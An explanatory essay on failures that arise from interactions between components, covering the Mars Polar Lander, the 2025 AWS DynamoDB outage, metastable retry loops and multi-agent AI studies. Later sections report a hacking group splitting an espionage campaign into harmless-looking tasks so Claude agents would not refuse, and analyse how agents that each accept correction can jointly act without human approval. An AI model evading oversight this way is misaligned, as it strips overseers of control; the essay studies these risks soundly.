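# Failures That Arise from Interactions Between Agents, and Why They Are Hard to Predict

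## What separates an interaction failure from a component failure

A component failure is a loss caused by a part of a system failing to meet its specification. An interaction failure is a loss caused by the way parts affect one another, and it can happen even when every part meets its specification. A part, or component, is anything with its own specification, such as a valve, a computer program or an AI agent. Safety engineers drew the distinction for nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft because the two kinds of loss call for different repairs. It matters again now that people give groups of AI agents shared tasks.

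### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999, and never made contact from the surface. It sent no data during the descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a review board. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board saw "little doubt" that the probable cause was the descent engines shutting down too early, but it could not rule out alternatives. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, which contains the board's findings as presented to Congress, lists six other plausible causes, including a landing site that no lander could survive and a micrometeoroid hit on the heat shield.

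The board reconstructed the likely sequence of events in the software chapter of JPL's report. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the foot touched the ground. The flight software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because thrust after that could tip the lander over. A signal from any one leg was therefore enough to trigger the shutdown, provided it appeared in two consecutive samples, 10 milliseconds apart.

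The legs unfolded at about 1,500 meters, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal. Engineers had seen this signal in tests, where it typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always cover two samples, and one between 10 and 20 milliseconds might, depending on the timing. When a signal covered two samples, the software set the flag for that leg to "touchdown."

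The flag had no effect at first, because the software could not cut the engines until the radar showed an altitude of 40 meters. At that height, the software checked for faulty sensors. It would treat any sensor that still showed contact as broken and ignore it from then on. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check. But nothing had reset the flag, which was still set to "touchdown," so the software shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour).

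Engineers later tested a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, by unfolding its legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber. Both times, at least one leg gave a signal long enough to have caused the shutdown. The repair for the 2001 lander was one line of code that reset the flag.

### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats the lander as a standard case of what she calls a component interaction accident. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she points out that noise from the legs was normal and expected, and that the software responded to it as its requirements prescribed. The designers had not accounted for all the ways unfolding legs could affect engine control. Thomas (2024), in teaching slides on Leveson's approach, says of the lander, "No single component failed!" Leveson contrasts this kind of accident with a component failure accident, in which one or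 more parts fail, sometimes in a cascade.

For Leveson, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Reliability is then the probability that a component meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses.

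Reliability and safety don't guarantee each other. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighborhood. A fail-safe machine can break down every week without hurting anyone. Sometimes increasing one property reduces the other. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

Reliability and safety belong to different levels of a system. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a bench, but as Leveson argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, no one can say whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it will be used in. The same is true of a software module. A module can be perfectly reliable, giving the same correct output for the same input every time, and still be dangerous. According to *An STPA Primer* (2013), this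 happens when its requirements specify unsafe behavior.

Component failures and interaction failures need different repairs. Sturdier materials and spare parts make component failures rarer, and engineers usually treat these failures as random events with some probability. An interaction failure built into the design is not random in this way, because the same conditions will cause it again. A spare copy of the lander's software would also have cut the engines. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, warns that redundancy can make interaction accidents more likely, and in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* she attributes this to the complexity that redundancy adds.

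### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow had taken up a different question, which systems are prone to such losses, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His answer, which he published in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984) and condensed in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, places systems along two dimensions.

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. Perrow's example is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Trouble in one stage can then appear somewhere the operators are not looking. Feedback loops, shared connections, and instruments that show the plant's state only indirectly also add to complexity. Perrow calls systems without these features linear.

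The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part reaches others quickly, and there is little slack to intervene. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and nobody can improvise a substitute for a missing part. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that a loosely coupled system can absorb a failure or unplanned behavior without becoming unstable.

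The two dimensions make a grid with four corners. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, because when part of it fails, everyone understands what has happened but nobody can stop the failure from spreading to other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Assembly lines and post offices are linear and loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues remark that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, but the dam suggests that it doesn't have to, and Perrow's grid depends on treating the two as separate. A system can also move within the grid, as air traffic control did when separation rules and narrow routes became feasible and made it less tightly coupled.

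Perrow expects what he calls system accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, but he uses the term slightly differently from Leveson. His system accidents begin with failures, often small ones, that combine in a way nobody anticipated. Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any of them separately. Leveson's interaction accidents need no failure at all, and her definition of component failure accidents includes multiple and cascading failures, so it could arguably include Three Mile Island. The broad definition of an interaction failure, a loss that comes from how parts affect one another, covers both Three Mile Island and Leveson's lander example. This breadth creates some overlap between the categories, because an accident can involve broken parts while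 its outcome still depends on how they combined.

### Three tests

A cooling pump failure is an easier case to classify than the lander. Suppose the pump's bearings wear out, the pump stops, and the machine it serves overheats.

An agent is a component that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. Today it is usually a language model that can use tools, such as a file editor. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, by design or by accident. Suppose an online shop asks one agent to add a discount to its price calculation and another to correct a rounding error in it. Both open the same file, and the discount agent saves its version first. The rounding agent, still working from the copy it opened earlier, then saves over that version, so the file has the correct rounding but no discount. Database engineers call this a lost update, and they knew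 about it long before language models.

| Test | Worn-out pump | Mars Polar Lander | Two agents, one file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: did any part breach its own? | Yes | Depends on the document | No, unless a rule covered shared files |
| Isolation: would that part have gone wrong by itself? | Yes | No | No |
| Reliability: would a more reliable part have prevented the loss? | Yes | No | No |

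The pump is a clear case of component failure. Its bearings would have seized on a test bench just as they did in the plant, and better bearings would have lasted longer.

Whether the lander's software failed depends on which specification it is judged against. JPL's system requirements included a sentence that the use of sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface," a height that engineers later changed to 40. It was meant to protect against faulty sensors and passing false signals, although it mentioned neither. Engineers copied every requirement except that one into the separate software specification. Under the remaining requirements, the software had to sample the sensors throughout the descent, mark a sensor as bad if it showed contact when the 40-meter gate opened, and declare a landing after two consecutive signals from a good sensor. The code did all of this but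 did not meet the system requirements. Leveson's claim that the software did not fail is therefore best read as a claim about the software specification, which the programmers were working from, and in that sense she is right.

The lander is a much clearer example of parts that seem to work when tested in isolation. A leg that gives a 25-millisecond false signal as it unfolds on a test bench does no harm. When testers gave the software a sensor signal that was stuck permanently on, it marked the sensor as bad, ignored it, and cut the engines when the other legs touched down. Nobody tested a signal that came and went. The fault surfaced only when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, noticed his mistake and let go. He had accidentally imitated the brief false signal from a real leg, and the engines shut down before the landing.

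The reliability test assumes that a component's specification doesn't change. Making the sensor more reliable, in Leveson's sense, would only have made it do the same thing more dependably, and this is also true of the software. A sensor that gave no signal while the legs unfolded would have saved the mission, but it would have had a different specification.

Whether either of the two agents failed to meet its specification can't be settled until someone has written one. Each agent carried out the task it was given. One could argue that a competent programmer checks whether a file has changed before saving over it, so an agent that skips the check has failed at its job. That is true if the instructions required the check or everyone involved assumed it. Leveson's rule is that there can be no failure where there are no requirements, either specified or assumed. People often give agents a task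 in a sentence or two without saying how to act toward other agents, so specifications will often have this gap.

Isolation is the most useful test here because it does not depend on documentation. Either agent, working alone, would have left a correct file. Researchers can run the test as an experiment by giving one agent the whole task with the same information and comparing the results, which is known as a single-agent baseline. If the lone agent makes the same mistake, interaction probably did not cause it. Greater reliability would not have helped, because an agent that never made arithmetic errors would still have erased the discount. The fix is a rule about the shared file, such as a lock or a version check.

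The tests do not always agree. At Three Mile Island, parts did fail, and a more reliable part might have prevented the combination of failures that caused the accident, so two of the tests point toward component failure. But each failure alone would have been a minor problem that operators knew how to handle. An accident like this should be described as both a component failure and an interaction failure, because either description alone would leave out part of what went wrong.

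### Where a component ends

All three tests assume that someone has already divided the system into parts. Change the division and the answers can change with it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* attributes the lander's loss simply to a "software flaw." That is fair if the flight software is treated as one component, since it cut the engines in mid-air. Inside the software, however, the failure came from an interaction, as it did in the larger accident. One routine sampled the sensors and stored the result in a flag, and another checked at 40 meters which sensors were healthy. Each routine made sense on its own. But the health check covered the sensors' present state while the flag recorded a past signal, so a sensor could pass as healthy while its old false signal still counted. An interaction failure inside a component looks like a component failure from outside.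 The lander's loss is likewise a component failure if the whole lander is treated as one component of a Mars program.

The division can also shift with what counts as a component. A short commentary on aviation safety, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, observes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. On that view, every interaction failure is the failure of some interface, so there might be no separate category of interaction failures. Perrow's own list of components has a similar effect, since it includes the design and the procedures alongside the equipment and the operators. If a design is a component, then a faulty design is a failed component, and the lander's failure becomes a component failure instead of an interaction failure.

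This makes the classification relative but not arbitrary. A sensible definition of a component is anything that somebody specifies, tests and can replace as a unit. The lander's legs, sensors and software count as separate components because different people were responsible for them and tested them separately. Once those boundaries are fixed and the governing document is named, whether a part breached its specification is a question of fact.

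The location of a repair doesn't settle whether one component failed or the failure came from an interaction, because the easiest place to make a repair may not be where someone could see that it was needed. On the lander, the repair was one added line of software, but a programmer who had only the software and its specification had no reason to write that line. The reason lay in the legs. The board thought the engineer responsible for the sensors would probably have known about the false signals, but he was not at the meetings where colleagues went through the code.

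When several agents behind a chat window confuse one another and give a customer a wrong answer, the customer sees one faulty product, while the developer sees a failure between agents. A single agent also consists of a language model, written instructions, stored notes and tools, so a failure within it could be called an interaction failure too. Any count of how often agents fail "through interaction" therefore depends on what the people counting treated as one agent.

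### Emergent failures

Some interaction failures are emergent, meaning that analysts did not predict them from studying each part separately. Leveson uses "emergent" more broadly, for any property that exists only at the level of the whole, such as the shape of an apple, which does not exist in its cells. In her sense, safety is also emergent. Philosophers have stricter definitions, some of which require that prediction be impossible in principle, whereas the first definition requires only that analysts did not in fact predict the failure.

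If the online shop's developers had tested the rounding agent alone and noticed that it saves files without checking for changes, they could have predicted the clash from that one agent. By that standard, the lost discount would still have been an interaction failure, but not an emergent one.

The lander's failure qualifies as emergent, though the engineers came close to catching the fault more than once. A leg test on June 16, 1997, showed the false signal, but nobody recognized its importance. Two weeks later, a team reviewed the touchdown code line by line without considering the signal. In June 1998, engineers ran the right test, unfolding the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not unfold the legs again.

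One more review, this time of the whole descent, could have caught the problem. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts examined how the landing could fail. They listed premature triggering of a touchdown sensor as a possibility, but the contractor's description of the software design and testing left them with no concerns about it. They issued their final report on December 1, two days before the lander arrived.

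## Failures between parts that each work as specified

Engineers often argue that a system is safe by proving properties of a few parts at a time and then combining the proofs. *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides by Rushby from the research institute SRI International, describes two ways the system can still fail when every proof is correct.

### Two gaps in a proof

Rushby calls one such failure an unanticipated interaction. Engineers prove that parts A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run together, P no longer holds, because C affects how A and B interact and the proof of P left C out. A and B still behave correctly, and so does C, since the only requirement anyone set for it was Q.

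The online shop's lost discount fits this pattern, with the price file as A, the discount agent as B and the rounding agent as C. According to Rushby, this gap is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

Designers can block some of the ways C affects A and B. For example, they can partition a computer so that one program cannot write into another's memory or use up the whole processor. But software partitions don't stop parts from affecting one another through the physical machine. Rushby's example is the tires and fuel tanks of Concorde. In 2000, a Concorde crashed after debris from a burst tire struck the wing and a fuel tank ruptured.

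The other gap is an unanticipated requirement. The engineers verify P, Q and R for the whole system, and all three hold in operation, but the system still fails because it lacks some property S that nobody thought to require. Trying to verify S would have exposed the problem, but S can be hard to think of because it may not be expressible in the terms used to specify the parts. For example, a carmaker wants no collisions, but the specifications for a brake or a steering column have no term for a collision.

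Testing the complete system helps with unanticipated interactions, because C is present when the engineers check P. It helps much less with a missing requirement, because the tests still cover only the properties someone has listed.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, to 2:20 p.m. the next day. According to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025), the outage affected most of the services in the region, which is AWS's most popular.

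AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Two kinds of program keep DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records current. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and periodically writes a new plan for how much traffic each load balancer should get. An Enactor takes the latest plan and writes it into DNS, working through a list of endpoints, the names that customers' programs connect to. AWS ran three Enactors in separate zones, each able to do the whole job, so that updates would continue if one failed.

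Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On October 19, one Enactor passed this check, then had unusually long delays and had to retry its update on several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner kept producing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every endpoint. The second Enactor then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.

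At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its freshness check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up found the old plan, many generations behind, and deleted it. The deletion removed every address for the endpoint, so programs looking up DynamoDB got an empty answer. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked every Enactor from making further updates, so people had to intervene to repair the record.

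Engineers had identified DNS as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Customers could connect again by 2:40, as old DNS answers stored on their side expired, but the outage continued for more than eleven hours after that.

### How the failure moved on

Most of the remaining problems began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

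When DynamoDB returned at 2:25, the program began renewing the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse," an overload that sustained itself after the database had recovered. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the management hosts. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease.

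New servers could now start, but each needed a network configuration before it could communicate, and hours' worth of configurations had piled up. By 6:21 the program that distributes them had fallen behind, and customers were getting servers with no working connection. Distribution returned to normal at 10:36.

The delay then caused false failures in the health checks of AWS's load-balancing service. The checking system put new servers to work before their network configuration had arrived, so some checks failed although the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Results alternated between failing and passing, and machines dropped out of DNS and came back. The alternation added load to the checking system and slowed it, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. Engineers turned off the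 automatic failover at 9:36, and the connection errors stopped.

A smaller failure that night had a similar cause. AWS's customer support site moved to another region, as intended. It was also designed to bypass a subsystem holding account information unless that subsystem responded successfully. The subsystem responded, but with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

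### Defect or interaction

AWS describes the cause both as a "latent defect" in the DNS automation and as an "unlikely interaction" between two Enactors. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of several processes acts first.

"Defect" is a fair word because the software already contained a definite, correctable mistake before October 19. The mistake is also a familiar one. The blog post *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) classifies it as a time-of-check to time-of-update flaw, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The lost discount in the online shop had much the same cause. The post describes the way the race unfolds as foreseeable to anyone who knows concurrent systems. The phrase "unlikely interaction" makes the outage sound more like bad luck than it was.

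This failure required two Enactors, although the word "defect" suggests a faulty part. A lone Enactor, however slow, would have had no newer plan to overwrite, and its clean-up would not have deleted the plan it had just installed. An engineer could therefore have watched a single Enactor for years without seeing the failure. The second Enactor was there for reliability, and Leveson had this kind of accident in mind when she warned about redundancy. In Rushby's terms, the Planner and one Enactor keep a valid plan in place, and adding an identical Enactor breaks that guarantee.

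The defect explains the empty DNS record, but not why EC2 still could not renew its leases at 4 a.m. AWS's response covered more than the defect. It switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, test the lease-recovery process, and add a throttle that responds to queue length.

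A model checker might have found the race beforehand. This is a program that works through every order in which the steps of a system can happen and looks for one that breaks a given rule. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified version of the system from AWS's public account, with one Planner and two Enactors, and set the rule that the active plan must never be deleted. The checker found an order that breaks this rule. The fast Enactor applies plan 4, and its clean-up removes plans 1 and 2. The slow Enactor then applies plan 3, which makes it the active plan, and the clean-up resumes and deletes it.

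Younas's rule is a good example of Rushby's S. Once somebody had written it down, a small model was enough to find the failure. However, Younas started with a more roundabout rule and took this one from AWS's account of the outage, and he acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. The experiment is good evidence that the race could have been found, but weaker evidence that an engineer would have known to check this rule beforehand.

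Even with the right rule, a model can miss a race if it merges steps that the real system runs separately. The TLA+ post describes a translation of Younas's model that treated everything an Enactor does as one uninterrupted step, so no race could occur. The race appeared once the author split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. The post suggests that Amazon's engineers had separated those steps for speed.

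### Agents that keep to their roles

Groups of AI agents have fewer guarantees than this. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that existing methods for constraining agents each act on a single agent or a single turn, and that none certifies the combined system. It proposes a way to do so. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether any theory can determine when a multi-agent system is more or less reliable than its components.

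In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that arise when agents have fixed roles and none is responsible for stopping to ask or replan. In their clearest experiment, they gave ambiguous requests to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which always asked what the user meant when it worked alone. They then built a travel pipeline, in which a planner passed an itinerary to four booking agents, and a trading pipeline, in which a parser passed orders to two executing agents. Across four ambiguous requests, each repeated three times, the first agent never asked. It picked a Springfield without checking which one the user meant, and it turned an unspecified trade into an order to buy. In the two scenarios where the later agents had enough information to notice the ambiguity, they never asked either.

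Interaction may not have caused the change from 0% to 100%. The first agent went wrong before any other agent had sent it a message. The difference was in its instructions, which now cast it as a planner or a parser. A better single-agent baseline would give one agent those same instructions with no other agents downstream. The experiment does show that splitting a job into roles can remove a safeguard that the undivided model had. Each agent did the work its role called for, but no role required an agent to question an unclear request.

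In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had one agent divide a user's request for a market-research report on a new coffee shop among three worker agents. They varied how vague the request was, across three levels, and whether the workers could see it. They ran each of the six combinations three times, and another model, GPT-5, scored the duplicated work from 1 to 10. All eighteen trials had some duplication, but the workers duplicated more when they could see the user's request, so the additional information made coordination worse.

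Moderately ambiguous requests gave some of the worst scores, with 6, 7 and 8 in the three runs where workers saw the request. Huang and colleagues call this a key finding and explain that agents follow a clear assignment and improvise under a very vague one, but that under a half-specified one their improvising conflicts with their assigned limits. This is plausible, but the moderate request also suited only two workers, and the allocator should have left the third idle but did not. The extra worker could explain the scores without any special effect of moderate ambiguity. Some of this duplication is also an ordinary component failure, because the allocator was instructed to avoid overlapping assignments.

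The other three experiments on fixed roles are harder to interpret:

- Three agents with conflicting cultural norms planned a festival over ten rounds. Without a mediator, only one run in three reached the agreement threshold of 8 out of 10, and only sporadically. When a summarizing agent proposed compromises, all three runs did. But the same agent awarded the scores, so in the mediated runs it was grading agreement on its own proposals.
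- A three-agent trading pipeline had the main goal of protecting the user's money and an initial order that market news later contradicted, such as never to sell. Only one of twelve runs changed course early. A single trader with the same conflicting orders might have held on too, and the experiment had no such baseline.
- In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points whenever it stood idle waiting for a slower picking agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o mini never did. Huang and colleagues count any such switch as a failure, although their own definition requires that performance fall, and helping a slow colleague may raise it.

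### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Safety measures that work on each agent can also fail for the group. An agent that refuses harmful requests offers little protection if none of the requests it receives looks harmful. Anderson cites an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a hacking group known as GTG-1002. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and handed these to other Claude agents.

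In that case people set out to defeat the safeguard, but no such intent is necessary. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of AI agents can lack corrigibility even if every member has it. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The result is more general than those in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which studied special cases with two agents.

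The analysis starts from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting brings a benefit u, which may be negative, and switching off brings zero. The person knows u, while the agent has only a belief about it. If the agent waits, the person approves with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where β measures how erratic the person is. When β is near 0, the person almost always chooses correctly, and when β is very high, the person approves about half the time, whatever the value of u. The agent is corrigible if it expects at least as much benefit from waiting as from either acting or switching off.

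If the agent's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. An uncertain agent gains by asking, because the person may stop it from doing harm, but an agent that is confident or thinks the person is erratic does better to decide for itself.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the other agents have switched off. They define corrigibility for a group using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without randomized choices, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else.

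In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent, and a marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without asking the manager, ask the manager first, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the joint benefit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other, each with a variance of 1, and β is 1. Each cell below gives agent 1's expected benefit and then agent 2's.

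| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to ask, by 0.49 to 0.48. The same is true with the agents reversed, so each is individually corrigible, but only narrowly. If both ask, however, agent 1 does slightly better by switching to launching, 0.41 against 0.39. Once it launches, agent 2 does better by launching too, 0.10 against 0.03. Both launching is the only equilibrium, even though each agent expects more from both asking. An agent that asks lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the asking agent expects to lose money.

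Agrawal and colleagues derive a general test for an agent whose partner is acting. The agent's marginal contribution is the joint benefit minus the benefit of the partner's action alone, and the agent is corrigible if this contribution passes the single-agent test. For agent 1, the contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. Sharing the budget removed much of the uncertainty that had made asking worthwhile, so the limit σ²/2β drops from 0.5 to 0.16, while the expected gain drops only from 0.48 to 0.384.

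If the joint benefit is u₁ + u₂, the marginal contribution is u₁ and each agent faces the same decision as it would alone, so corrigibility carries over to the group for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because adding a constant of 0.15 to the joint benefit pushes an agent with a mean of 0.4 past the limit of 0.5. But that agent was already close to the limit. An agent with a mean of 0.2 would still wait while its partner acted, so agents with some margin can tolerate small departures from the additive case.

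The proof is about idealized agents that calculate expected benefits exactly, and nobody has shown that groups of language models behave this way. The main analysis assumes two agents that choose at the same time, without communicating, and know each other's beliefs. They have the same true payoff and answer to one person. If the agents are certain of the benefits and the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives.

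Communication would help in some cases but not others. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act, while a nation whose system waits as the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so a credible promise to wait would keep the other side waiting. Such a promise would not be enough in the advertising firm, because agent 1 prefers to launch even when it knows that agent 2 will ask. The firm would have to change the payoffs, for instance by giving each campaign its own budget so that their benefits add together.

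## Feedback loops that keep a failure going

An overloaded computer system can stay in a bad state after the disturbance that caused it ends, because the system's parts keep reacting to one another in ways that preserve that state, much as the two advertising agents did. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named these events metastable failures. One jammed EC2's lease queue in October 2025 after the database it depended on had recovered.

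### Stable, vulnerable and trapped

A system is in the stable state when its load is low enough that it recovers by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the load is higher. The system still copes, but a large enough disturbance, called the trigger, can push it into the metastable failure state, where it does almost no useful work. It stays there after the trigger has gone because a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps it overloaded.

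AWS engineer Marc Brooker describes a typical case in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*. A short fault lets requests pile up in a queue. The system still works through every request, but its answers arrive after the clients (the programs that sent the requests) have stopped waiting, so it stays busy without helping anyone. Engineers call the rate of useful work goodput, to distinguish it from throughput, which counts everything the system completes.

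Operators often choose to run a system in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022; not the Huang and colleagues who tested agents in fixed roles) give an example in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of earlier answers, handles 90% of requests, the database can support 3,000 requests a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. In one common design, the cache refills only when the database answers in time. An overloaded database does not, so the cache can stay nearly empty long after its own fault is over.

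### A retry loop, worked through

In a simplified example, a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and clients retry each failed request up to three times. When the server is overloaded, every answer arrives after its client has given up waiting, so the server completes nothing useful.

Suppose the ordinary load is 600 requests a second, and a brief spike takes it to 1,100. Every request fails, so clients send each one four times, the original attempt and three retries. When the spike ends, clients go back to making 600 new requests a second, but the server receives 600 × 4 = 2,400. That is still more than it can handle, so the requests keep failing and clients keep retrying.

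The server can stay trapped whenever its ordinary load L is above 250, because 4L is then more than 1,000.

| Ordinary load per second | Load while requests succeed | Load while every request fails | After the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 800 | Recovers |
| 300 | 300 | 1,200 | Stays trapped |
| 900 | 900 | 3,600 | Stays trapped |

Before the spike, the server looks healthy at all three loads, as it would at any load up to 1,000. Its vulnerable range is between 250 and 1,000. Within that range, the server is more fragile at higher loads, so it takes a much larger spike to push it over the limit at a load of 300 than at 900.

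The server ran at 600 without trouble before the failure, but to recover it, operators must now cut new requests below 250 or change the retry rule. Allowing one retry instead of three would raise the threshold to 500, which is still too low to free a server with a load of 600. With no limit on retries, no load is safe. Huang and Magnusson's group proved a general version of this calculation, in which the safe load is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply load or shrink capacity.

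The size of the vulnerable range depends on how much work the server wastes when overloaded, as well as on how often clients retry. The threshold of 250 requests a second assumes that overload destroys all useful work. If the server still completed 100 useful requests a second while overloaded, and each attempt had the same chance of success, the threshold would be about 291. If it completed 500, the threshold would be about 533. If it completed 1,000, it would soon catch up with an ordinary load of 600, and the retries would stop.

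An overloaded database can use most of its capacity on requests that fail. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a MongoDB database handled about 6,200 successful requests a second from clients that waited three seconds and retried up to four times. After the researchers briefly restricted the main server's processor, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and successes fell to about 600. The database did not recover when the processor returned to normal.

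*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates similar behavior in a system with less spare capacity. The server can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and resend any request every four steps until it is answered. The system recovers from a mild surge in demand, but after a worse one the backlog grows without limit, even though demand has returned to 30. By then, the server is spending much of its capacity on retries of requests it has already served.

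Farahbakhsh and colleagues object to defining these failures by overload, which they consider a symptom. They attribute the failures to a cycle of parts that each restore order alone but disturb one another when combined. A server alone clears its queue, and a client alone gets an answer by retrying. Whether the cycle takes hold depends on the order in which the system does its work. This suggests that, instead of turning customers away, the server can keep original requests in a separate queue and serve them before any retries. Their account also covers failures without overload, such as one at a gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. The objection is a good one because the retry calculation leads to the same conclusion about wasted work, although most of the documented cases so far are overloads.

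### Evidence from public incident reports

Bronson and colleagues worked from simplified versions of failures at Facebook and gave no count. Huang and Magnusson's group read hundreds of public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies to find out how common the pattern was. They looked for a temporary trigger, a process that multiplied the resulting work, and typical repairs, such as turning away part of the load. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 cases at 11 organizations.

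Just over a third of the outages with a known duration lasted 4 to 10 hours, the most common range. The shortest lasted about ten minutes, and the longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days. Retries sustained over half of the failures. An engineer's error or a hidden software bug helped trigger about 45% of all the failures, and a spike in load helped trigger about 35%. Engineers reduced the load directly in more than half of the cases.

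The survey's 22 cases don't show how often metastable failures happen, because the researchers searched for this kind of failure and companies mainly publish reports on serious outages. Some reports left out so much that the researchers had to use judgment to classify the failure, and the survey marks those cases as only plausible. The best indication of frequency is the survey's finding that metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. This is a small sample from one company, but it is enough to show that such loops are a regular cause of large outages.

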